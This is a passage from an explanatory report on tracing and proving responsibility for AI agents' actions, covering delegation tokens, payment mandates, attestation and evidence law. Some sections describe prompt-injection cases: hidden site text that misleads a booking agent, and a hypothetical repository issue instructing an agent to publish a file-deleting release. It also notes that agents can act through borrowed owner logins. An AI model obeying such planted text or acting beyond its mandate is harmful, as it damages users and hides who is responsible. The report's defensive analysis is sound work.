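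Two proposals would fill some of these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain. They define six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain each service sees. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards also have no consistent way to classify actors, so an investigator may not be able to tell from a token whether "users-agent" is a language model, an ordinary program or a person.

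### Authority that can only narrow

An agent that passes on a task should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, calls this narrowing "attenuation". If A₀ is what the person authorised and A₁, A₂ and so on are what each agent in turn receives, then:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Each set of permissions in the chain contains the next one. If a user lets an agent spend up to €900 on flights, that agent can authorise another to spend €600 but not €1,200. Ganesan applies the same rule to mandates. Reece wants any service to be able to check the whole chain of delegation from the credentials it receives. Token exchange doesn't offer this, and a service often has to trust that the token's issuer enforced the limits.

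Narrowing alone doesn't prevent an agent from applying its authority to the wrong thing. An agent with permission to change bookings might be tricked into changing another passenger's booking, a failure known as the "confused deputy". Reece therefore requires two conditions for every action:

- the agent's authority covers this kind of action
- the person it acts for is entitled to this particular booking, file or account

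A simpler remedy would be to give the agent exactly its user's permissions, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then have them too.

The identity of the principal who starts the chain also has to stay the same from one agent to the next, and the last service has to be able to check that no agent in between has changed it. Reece defines the principal as a human "or other ultimately-accountable entity", so a chain that starts with a company would meet the requirement.

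### Crossing from one organisation to another

Inside a company, one login system can identify every employee and every agent. When an unfamiliar booking agency contacts an airline on behalf of a stranger, the airline has no such system. Reece divides the airline's problem into two parts. The airline has to obtain the agency's public keys, which the agency could publish openly, and establish that they belong to the real agency rather than an impostor.

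Better infrastructure can solve only the problem of obtaining keys. Reece argues that somebody always has to first connect a key to a real organisation, though the airline needs to do this only once, because the agency can use its old keys to vouch for new ones. As with the passkey, signatures can only carry forward an identity that has already been established by other means.

The airline also has to know whether the permission is still valid. It could ask the organisation that issued the permission before every action, but that would be slow, would fail whenever the issuer was offline, and would let the issuer learn where its users' agents went. Reece prefers that the airline keep a local list of revoked permissions and refuse requests when the list is too old. If the airline accepts lists up to ten minutes old, a permission that a user cancels at noon may work until 12:10.

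Some actions, such as a payment above a threshold, are serious enough to need a human decision at the time. Each delegation of authority must include this requirement so that no agent in the chain can drop it. The developers of EMILIA and OASNT told Reece that they had met much of this requirement, but neither system fully carries it along the chain. Reece's own system reportedly covers all ten of the draft's requirements, though the details are still to come.

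The August draft is an individual's proposal that describes the problem without choosing a solution. It concludes that no widely deployed mechanism supports revocation and a combined audit trail while also letting a service in one organisation check a whole delegation chain from another without calling back.

### Delegation tokens

South and colleagues strengthen the start of the chain by having the user sign the delegation. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens:

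- **User ID token:** the login provider's ordinary statement about the user.
- **Agent ID token:** a description of the agent, which can include its capabilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token:** the user's signed authorisation, with its limits and expiry date and a reference to each of the other two tokens.

A service that receives all three tokens can check that this user authorised this agent, without relying only on what an authorization server reports. But the user ID token is the same kind used in everyday logins, so the chain reaches a legal name only if the login provider has the user's legal name.

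The delegation also has to express what the user wants. A rule such as "this folder is read-only" is unambiguous, and ordinary software can enforce it. "Don't share sensitive data" is easier to write and covers more situations, but two readers may interpret it differently. South and colleagues conclude that plain language is not reliable enough to enforce limits by itself. They suggest that a language model translate the user's request into precise rules for the user to review, but they leave evaluating how well models do this to future work.

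### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates for shopping. In the current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the checkout, which is the merchant's signed list of the purchase details. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the hashes no longer match.

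When the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. When the user is absent, the process has more steps:

1. The user approves "open" mandates, which contain limits such as a budget, and the agent's public key.
2. The agent shops and obtains a signed checkout from the merchant.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

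*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an earlier version of the protocol, which had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate and required the user's approval at every step. The newer version is more convenient, but the user signs before the cart exists, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes in a security analysis of version 0.2. The signature can therefore show only which limits the user accepted.

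AP2 allows language models to do the shopping, but it requires ordinary, predictable code for every verification and for the "trusted surface", the screen on which the user gives consent. This division is sensible because a merchant's hidden instructions can't make ordinary code ignore a spending limit.

The first signature in the chain may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers, whose signatures can stand in for their users'. The chain then leads back only to the provider, and an investigator would have to ask the provider which customer was involved. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. AP2 may develop further under the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on passkeys. The alliance has received the protocol, according to documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates.

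### A cheap flight, hop by hop

The flight example from Kühlewind and Birkholz shows how a user's wishes can be lost even when every signature is valid. Suppose a user types "find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday". Economy fares start at €140. The user's agent drafts a mandate for one ticket to Lisbon on Friday at no more than €900, to allow for price rises. The user glances at it and approves it with a fingerprint.

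The user's agent sends the mandate to a booking agency's agent and asks for a suitable flight. The agency's agent asks the airline's agent for the best seat under €900. The airline's agent offers a non-cancellable business-class seat for €860, and the user's agent accepts. Suppose also that the companies trust the same authorization server.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
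|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user's phone | Someone who could unlock the phone approved a ticket for up to €900 | Who that was, and whether they noticed the limit |
| Request to the agency | The user's agent | The key named in the mandate requested a flight | Whether the request matched the conversation |
| Request to the airline | The authorization server | The server recorded the agency's agent as acting for this user | Why the agency's agent asked for the best seat |
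| Offer | The airline | The airline offered this seat on these terms | Whether cheaper seats were available |
| Acceptance | The user's agent | The key named in the mandate accepted this exact offer | Whether the user would have accepted it |

No agent exceeded its authority, because €860 is less than €900 and the mandate contained nothing about class or cancellation. The user's agent had turned the word "cheap" into a limit of €900, and all the later checks compared the purchase with that limit, not with what the user had typed.

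The agency's agent made things worse by asking for the best seat. If the records include both the request it received and the one it sent, they will show that change. The best evidence of the earlier change is the user's conversation with the agent, which none of these signatures covers. The auditing architecture would record that conversation and link it to the purchase. Attestation quotes from all three agents could confirm which software they were running, but that software may have worked exactly as built.

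A mandate that specified economy class, free cancellation and a limit of €200 would have prevented the purchase, because the airline's offer would have failed the check. Alternatively, the user's agent could have asked for approval of the final purchase, as AP2 does when the user is present. The user would then have seen "business class, non-cancellable, €860" before paying, but would have had to be available when the offer arrived.

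The person is unusually easy to identify in this example because a plane ticket carries the passenger's name, whereas a package registry receives no such name. But the passenger may not be the person who approved the purchase, since assistants book flights for their managers and a thief with an unlocked phone could book one for a friend.

The delegation history may also be lost. The last service in a similar chain may see only that "Agent D" is making a request, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

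### Shared devices and borrowed accounts

A delegation chain with perfect records can still be traced to the wrong person. If two people share a tablet and a PIN, either can approve a mandate and blame the other. The signature doesn't show which of them approved it, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as who was at home or who benefited.

Borrowed accounts are probably a bigger problem, because companies already use them routinely. Members of an OpenID Foundation group report that private equity firms let AI assistants log in to email and documents as a partner to investigate possible mergers. At some insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agent's work as the partner's or adjuster's. These are members' reports, not a survey, but the group considers credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems today.

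The group agrees with NIST that each agent should have its own credentials. But issuing them is not enough if the agent can still use its owner's. For example, a coding agent with access to its developer's logged-in browser may be able to publish a package through it without presenting a mandate.

A valid mandate shows what the agent was allowed to do, but the agent may have done something else by using its owner's login. Reece acknowledges that the requirements for delegation chains don't cover actions taken by that route. If the agent acts with the owner's credentials, no record can establish that the person who approved the action was separate from the agent that carried it out. Reece recommends that a verifier who can't rule out such a route report the result as indeterminate.

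### Approval by habit or under deception

W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt. A touch or a fingerprint is only an indication of that consent. South and colleagues, like Ganesan and NIST, worry that people will stop reading the prompts.

Users can easily get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything will approve a harmful one about once every 25 days. On most days, reading every request takes longer and leads to the same result.

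Fewer requests may therefore produce better evidence. South and colleagues would let fixed rules handle routine actions and save the prompts for rare or sensitive ones. But deciding which actions are sensitive is difficult. In the flight example, a ticket within the approved limit might have seemed routine.

An approval can also be misleading if the agent, or malware on the computer, shows the user one action and gets a signature for another. OASNT guards against this with a hash of the action and its details, a hash of the exact text the user is meant to read, and a fingerprint of the particular request. If anyone moves the approval to a different action, verification fails.

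Such a signature can prove which text the system was supposed to display. Proving that the text reached the screen requires separate evidence, and Reece cautions that the signature can't prove the user perceived or understood the text.

Attackers can also wear people down by making them approve the same action repeatedly. This can happen if a system uses up an approval whenever it checks one, even if it then refuses the action. An attacker submits a request that differs slightly from the approved one, the system refuses it, and the user has to approve the real action again. Reece calls this a denial of service aimed at the approving human, and requires systems to use up an approval only when they allow the action.

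None of this helps if the text is accurate but the reasons behind it are false. *Whispers of Wealth* emphasises that AP2's cryptography doesn't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. Hidden text on a travel site might cause the user's agent to conclude wrongly that economy class is sold out. The agent would then propose the business-class ticket, and the trusted surface would display it correctly. If the user approved, the records would contain the deceived user's clear signature but perhaps no trace of whoever wrote the hidden text.

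### Registered owners who are not in control

Criminals already pay people to open bank accounts and hand them over. The same method would work for agents. Someone could pay a student €200 to pass an identity check, then take the student's phone and PIN. Every later signature would be valid and the name would be real, but the student would know nothing about what the agent did.

This can also happen more innocently, as when an employee leaves a company and colleagues keep using the agent registered in that employee's name, or when a parent registers a device that a teenager uses. *Beyond the Mandate* points out that AP2 relies on identities, keys and credentials set up before the first mandate. If a key is registered to the wrong person at that point, every later mandate will repeat the error.

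The registered name is still useful as a lead. The student may remember who paid them, and the former employee can identify the colleagues. People may also be more reluctant to lend a key if investigators will come to them first. But an investigator who treats the name as proof of control could accuse an innocent person and cite valid signatures as evidence.

### The privacy objection

Identifying every agent's user would reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan (2026) raised this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* on 1 December, after the IETF's San Francisco meeting. That meeting included a session on agent auditing, which the IETF had declined to hold in July.

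Websites can already track what people read, but an agent's requests can also reveal what its user is trying to achieve and under what constraints. Flanagan describes someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that, but if the airline, hotel and pharmacy all see the same identifier, they can combine what they know.

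She also argues that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. This is right for most purchases. An airline needs to be paid and to know who is flying, but it doesn't need to know which other services the passenger's agent has used.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their records create a risk, because the information that passes between companies can reveal who took part earlier, how the task was divided and roughly how large it was. They suggest that a company replace the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless identifier before sending a request outside, and keep the key to it in its own audit store. An investigator could then recover the chain with that company's help, but a company that is itself under suspicion may not hand over the key.

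Flanagan's objection is strongest against permanent identifiers that every service can see, such as those in Drake's registry. It is weaker against records that stay sealed unless something goes wrong, but somebody has to be able to unseal them.

### Anonymous credentials and the missing name

An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. An issuer checks the person's details and signs them. The person can later prove to a website that they have a valid signature on, for example, an age over 18, without showing the signature itself. Each proof looks different, so two websites can't tell that they have dealt with the same person, even if they compare records with each other or with the issuer.

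Hiding some of a credential's fields offers less protection. AP2 requires the shopping agent to reveal only the limits that a merchant or payment company needs to check, which keeps an airline from seeing a user's hotel budget. But the open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so if the agent uses the same key everywhere, two merchants can recognise it.

Direct anonymous attestation, which hides the identity of a chip, applies the same idea to hardware. In many versions, the chip can create a separate, lasting pseudonym for each service. A package registry could then ban a chip that had published a harmful release, and the developer could not return with the same chip under a new account.

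A ban protects the registry's future users, but people who have already lost their files need the name of the person responsible. In the standard form of direct anonymous attestation, nobody can provide that name, not even the issuer.

Group signatures, a related technique, let any member of a group sign anonymously, but a designated party, the opener, holds a key that reveals which member signed. A court could order the opener to identify the developer who approved the harmful release, while everyone else stayed anonymous.

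The opener's key can also unmask people who have done nothing wrong. A hacker might steal it, or a government might demand the names of its critics. The designers can divide the key among five organisations and require any three to cooperate, which makes abuse harder but slows legitimate requests. Even then, the opener can reveal only the name recorded at enrolment, which could be that of the student who sold the phone.

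How much of this risk is reasonable depends on what the agent can do. A registry that distributes software to millions of computers has a good reason to require a name that a court can recover, but a website that lets agents compare flight prices does not.

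## How attestation would count in a dispute

Once the users who lost their files have a person's name, they still have to convince a judge that this person's agent published the harmful release. No court appears to have weighed an attestation quote about an AI agent yet, so the best guide to how one would treat it is the law on other machine records.

A judge decides whether to admit a quote as evidence and, if so, how much weight to give it. A bank handling a payment complaint only has to decide whether its customer authorised the payment. A regulator usually has more freedom than either. It can ask a company for the expected measurements, have its own engineers check the quote, and treat a mismatch as a reason to inspect the company's servers.

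### Getting a quote into a US court

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. For machine output, a party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The package registry could call an engineer to explain how the server's hardware measures software, who vouches for the hardware's key, and how the registry checked the nonce.

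Litigants rarely rely on this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions since January 2020 that discussed it. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 cases.

Some of the failures are a warning for anyone who plans to submit a quote. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages before trial because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A Mississippi court found that the certificates for a UPS truck's movement data similarly failed to address the system's accuracy. A registry that submitted only a printout reading "verification passed" could have the same problem.

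Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person describe the system in a written certification instead of testifying. The chip maker's digital certificate would not be enough, because it authenticates a key without describing the process. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certification for copied data, and this already relies on hashes. For example, an examiner can certify that a copied hard drive has the same hash as the original, and the court can accept the copy as exact.

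The committee notes to both rules, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), limit what such a certification can establish. If a plaintiff certifies a printout of a defamatory web page, the defendant can still deny putting the statement there. A defendant can also accept that investigators copied a hard drive correctly but argue that someone else put the data on it. Similarly, a developer could admit that the laptop's chip produced an agent's signature but deny asking for it.

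Certification does not overcome a hearsay objection either. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements people made outside court. It probably does not apply to register values, because no person stated them. But an action record may contain a colleague's message saying "the developer told me to release it". The registry would need a hearsay exception to use that message as proof of what the developer said.

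### Evidence produced by AI

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on a rule for evidence that comes from AI. Its proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. Such evidence would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony if a party offered it without an expert and a human witness would need to be an expert to testify to the same thing.

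Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The redraft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) covers only AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

An attestation quote probably falls outside the redraft, because hashing and signing involve no prediction. But the redraft could still affect disputes about agents. Suppose the company uses a language model to analyze 200,000 log entries, and the output is a finding that an attacker hijacked the agent. An investigator would have to qualify as an expert to give that opinion in court, so the company would ordinarily need an expert to explain the model's finding. Under the draft committee note, the judge would also consider whether anyone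 can reproduce or audit the output, which is difficult if the model's word choice is partly random.

The committee decided in May to consult technology experts before going further. By the Texas Law Review essay's calculation, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

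### Claims that a quote is forged

The committee is also preparing a rule for deepfakes, to hold in reserve until courts need it. Under its working draft of Rule 901(c), a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a January survey had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

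The draft would not cover a quote forged with a stolen key, because such a forgery requires no generative AI. But courts can already reject vague claims of forgery. Furman's report cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which the defence wanted to demonstrate how easily people can fake a text message. An appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. A court might similarly reject a company's attempt to disown a quote by citing published attacks, unless the company can show that its own server was vulnerable and that somebody had the necessary access.

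If the judge admits the quote, its weight depends largely on how easily the party who benefits from it could have produced it falsely. Suppose a company says that it ran the audited model, and the judge initially thinks this is as likely as not. A company that told the truth would have a 95% chance of producing a matching quote. If it rents its server from a reputable cloud provider, suppose that it would have only a 5% chance of doing so after swapping the model. The probability that it is telling the truth, given a matching quote, is then:

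0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

If the company owns the server and has engineers who could forge or relay a quote, that 5% might be 60%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

These percentages are invented, and judges rarely calculate this way. They show how the same valid quote can be strong evidence from one company and weak evidence from another.

### Qualified signatures in the EU

In the European Union, a mandate has the most secure legal status if its author signs it with a qualified electronic signature. Under Article 25 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification, such a signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signer's identity. An ordinary passkey has no such certificate. A court can't reject a passkey signature merely because it is electronic, but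 it has to decide for itself how much the signature proves.

Article 26 also requires that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use the signing key "under his sole control". This condition is hard to meet if an agent can use its owner's key at any time. The agent can't be the signer either, because the regulation defines a signatory as a natural person. Ganesan's separation of keys fits these rules well, because the human signs the mandate with one key and the agent signs its actions with another.

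A company can't make a qualified signature, but it can use an electronic seal. The company must control the key for a seal, but it doesn't need sole control, so its software can apply seals automatically. If the seal is qualified, the court presumes that the data is intact and came from the named company. Seals would suit records of an agent's actions, though a company can also seal a false record.

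### Disputed payments

When a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a card or banking app may "in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must supply supporting evidence.

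An attestation quote would give the bank better evidence about the device and its software. But it would still be a record of how somebody used a payment instrument, so the bank would probably need other evidence, such as messages in which the customer discussed the purchase. Business customers have less protection because their contracts can exclude Article 72.

The article helps a customer less if the agent spends badly within its limits. The user in the flight example approved a ticket for up to €900, and the agent paid €860. If the user gave this approval in the form agreed with the bank, the bank can argue that the payment was authorised. The user's complaint would then be about the agent's choice of ticket, and a claim against the agent's supplier or the booking agency would be more likely to succeed than a refund request.

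In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace these rules. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation kept the principle that a record of use does not necessarily prove authorisation.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

In criminal cases, courts in England and Wales instead presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. From 1984, anyone relying on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

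Horizon was the Post Office's accounting system, built by Fujitsu. It showed shortfalls in branch accounts where no money was missing, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them to the defendants.

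The presumption's role in this is uncertain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a website about the affair, says there is no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. But the article also explains that defendants such as Seema Misra found it hard to prove that the system had failed, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the evidence of the bugs and the sub-postmasters did not know what to ask for.

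Attestation would not have exposed the errors. A quote from a branch computer would have shown that it was running the approved version of Horizon, but the approved version was faulty. A prosecutor could have presented the matching hash as further proof that the money was missing. A judge might make the same mistake with an agent by assuming that an approved runtime must have kept an accurate log. A quote could have helped the defence in a smaller way by establishing exactly which version was running, so that an expert could look up its known bugs.

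The UK government asked for evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It suggested changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and keeping it for what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's action log would probably count as generated evidence, and its user's typed instructions as recorded evidence. In its announcement, the government worried that requiring proof that every device worked correctly could slow prosecutions.

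In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed removing the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her amendment would have let courts admit reasonably challenged computer evidence only once they were satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a supporter, responded to worries about delay by citing a minister's letter on other countries. France, for example, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Arbuthnot noted that criminal courts in such countries still function. He also had the impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill has since become law.

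### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep the kind of record that sub-postmasters lacked. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act does not require hardware attestation or an outside copy of the logs. It specifies the logs' minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified each result.

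As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duties will usually not apply to agents like those in this report's examples, which publish software or book flights, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

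Six months is also short compared with the deadlines for raising a dispute. A bank customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment under PSD2, and a claimant in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. A company could therefore comply with the act and still delete its logs before anyone complains.

### "It was not my agent"

In a civil case, the users who lost their files have to prove that the agent more likely than not belonged to the developer. A sound quote shows which runtime a genuine machine was running, but the users need other records, such as a sales receipt or a cloud provider's bill, to connect that machine to the developer.

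The users would also need evidence that this machine published the release. The best evidence would be a signature on the release from a login key that the registry had recorded under the developer's account. Network addresses and the developer's messages could support this evidence.

Given this evidence, the developer would in practice have to offer some explanation, such as a report that someone stole the laptop, but the legal burden of proof would still be on the users. The distinction matters if the developer's only possible explanation is that malware used the key, because they may be no better able to prove this than a sub-postmaster was to prove a bug in Horizon.

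### "It was mine, but someone hijacked it"

A valid attestation quote is consistent with this defence if the attacker used a prompt injection, because hidden text does not change the agent's measurements. It is evidence against a different defence, that malware replaced the runtime before the machine started.

The developer has the agent's inputs, so the developer will usually have to produce the text that misled the agent, a record of when the agent read it, and enough of the log to show that it led to the release. If an issue in a public repository contained hidden instructions to publish version 4.2 with an extra script, and the agent did so two minutes after reading it, the defence is convincing. The code host's copy of the issue would be better evidence than the developer's, since the developer could have added the hidden text after the damage was done.

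A developer who proves that the agent was hijacked may still be liable. In a negligence claim, the users would have to prove that the developer was careless to let the agent read strangers' messages and publish software without approval. The hijacking defence is stronger in a criminal case, where the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had the required intent.

### "The provider changed the model"

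Attestation is most useful for this defence when the agent runs its model on a machine that measures the weights. The developer can compare a quote from the day of the harm with one from an earlier day when the agent worked well. If the hashes of the weights differ, the model changed.

With a hosted model, the developer would need the provider's records or an attestation from the provider's own servers. The contract also matters, because some providers let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the newest one. A developer who chose the newest version would have little basis for complaining that the model had changed.

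To pass the blame to the provider, the developer would normally have to prove that the model changed and that the change caused the harm. Re-running the old model once proves little because its output is partly random. An expert could instead give each version the same task 1,000 times. If the old model published the harmful release in two trials and the new one in 300, the change is a plausible cause. That test is possible only if the provider still has the old weights, and the developer may need a court order to access them.

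### "I never approved this"

The relevant evidence here is the mandate and, for a high-risk action, the developer's separate approval, rather than the attestation quote. If that approval covers the exact release, the developer has to claim, to dispute it, that somebody else unlocked the device or that the screen showed something different.

The burden of proof depends on the type of dispute and the jurisdiction. In a payment dispute under PSD2, the bank has to prove authorisation. In a US contract dispute under UETA, the party relying on a signature has to show whose act it was. Italian law presumes that the owner of a qualified signing device used it, unless the owner proves otherwise. A developer whose flatmate had borrowed the device and PIN would therefore find it harder to dispute a signature in Milan than in Boston.

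Ordinary evidence may settle the dispute. Location data could show that the phone was at the developer's home while the developer was on a plane. If the developer thanked the agent for the release the next morning, the denial is hard to believe. The developer may also have approved the release in advance without noticing, as when a mandate allows any release that passes its tests. The developer could then truthfully say they never approved that particular release, but it would be a weak defence.

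### Fault, causation and intent

Even if the developer admits that the attested machine published the release, the users would still have to prove in a negligence claim that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss.

Evidence of fault would come mostly from outside the quote. The users might show that the developer had ignored an earlier warning or given the agent permission to publish every package on the account. To prove causation, they would need the package itself. An expert could check that its hash matches the release on the registry, then run it on a test computer to see whether it deletes files. If the users' disks had already failed, the release did not cause the loss, even if the attestation correctly identifies its source.

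A mismatch in the quote doesn't prove causation either. If the unapproved runtime differed from the approved one only by a corrected spelling mistake in its menus, the files would have disappeared anyway.

Intent depends on what a person knew and wanted. A message such as "publish it, they'll never trace us" is much stronger evidence of intent than any measurement. Among the technical records, a signed approval is the strongest evidence of intent, though a developer who approved a release called "minor fixes" may not have known what was in it.

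### Checking a quote years later

A dispute may reach court several years after the agent acted. An expert who wants to recheck the quote will then need records from several organisations.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | Why the expert needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Quote and nonce | The registry or its verifier | To confirm that the machine answered this particular request |
| Event log | The operator | To find out which programs the combined register value covers |
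| Reference values | The software's publisher | To match the measurements to a known runtime or model |
| Certificates and patch data from that day | The chip maker, or a verifier that saved them | To see whether the key and firmware were in good standing |
| Mandate, approval and displayed text | The registry and the authenticator | To establish what the person agreed to |
| Identity record | The login provider or registrar | To connect the approval key to a name |

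Losing one of these can make the others much less useful. If the publisher has closed and nobody saved its reference values, the expert can confirm that the hardware signed a hash but can't tell what software the hash represents.

A quote that passed in 2026 may fail a routine check in 2031 because certificates have expired or the chip maker now lists the firmware as out of date. The expert therefore has to check the quote against the data that applied in 2026. The registry can make this possible by saving that data with the quote and getting a timestamp for the bundle. Under eIDAS, courts presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate.

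Signatures may become weaker evidence over a longer period, because most quotes rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. Someone could then create a quote that appears to date from 2026. An old entry in a transparency log would help distinguish a genuine quote from a forged one if independent parties had kept the log's earlier root hashes.

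The operator has the most complete records and often the strongest motive to get rid of them. US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a judge tell the jury to assume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it. The judge can do this only if that party had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable care of it, can't replace it, and intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that deletes its logs on a fixed schedule, before it has reason to expect a claim, will usually avoid this penalty.

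Brinsa expects courts to rely more on a file's history, and that history usually belongs to a company. This would favour large operators over the people in dispute with them. Daniel Capra, who drafts proposals for the US evidence committee, has suggested that facts such as inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody could support a claim of fabrication. A customer's screenshot might have all three problems, which a company with attested servers could avoid. Customers would have a stronger case if the service gave them signed copies of the mandate, the action record and the quote when the agent acted.
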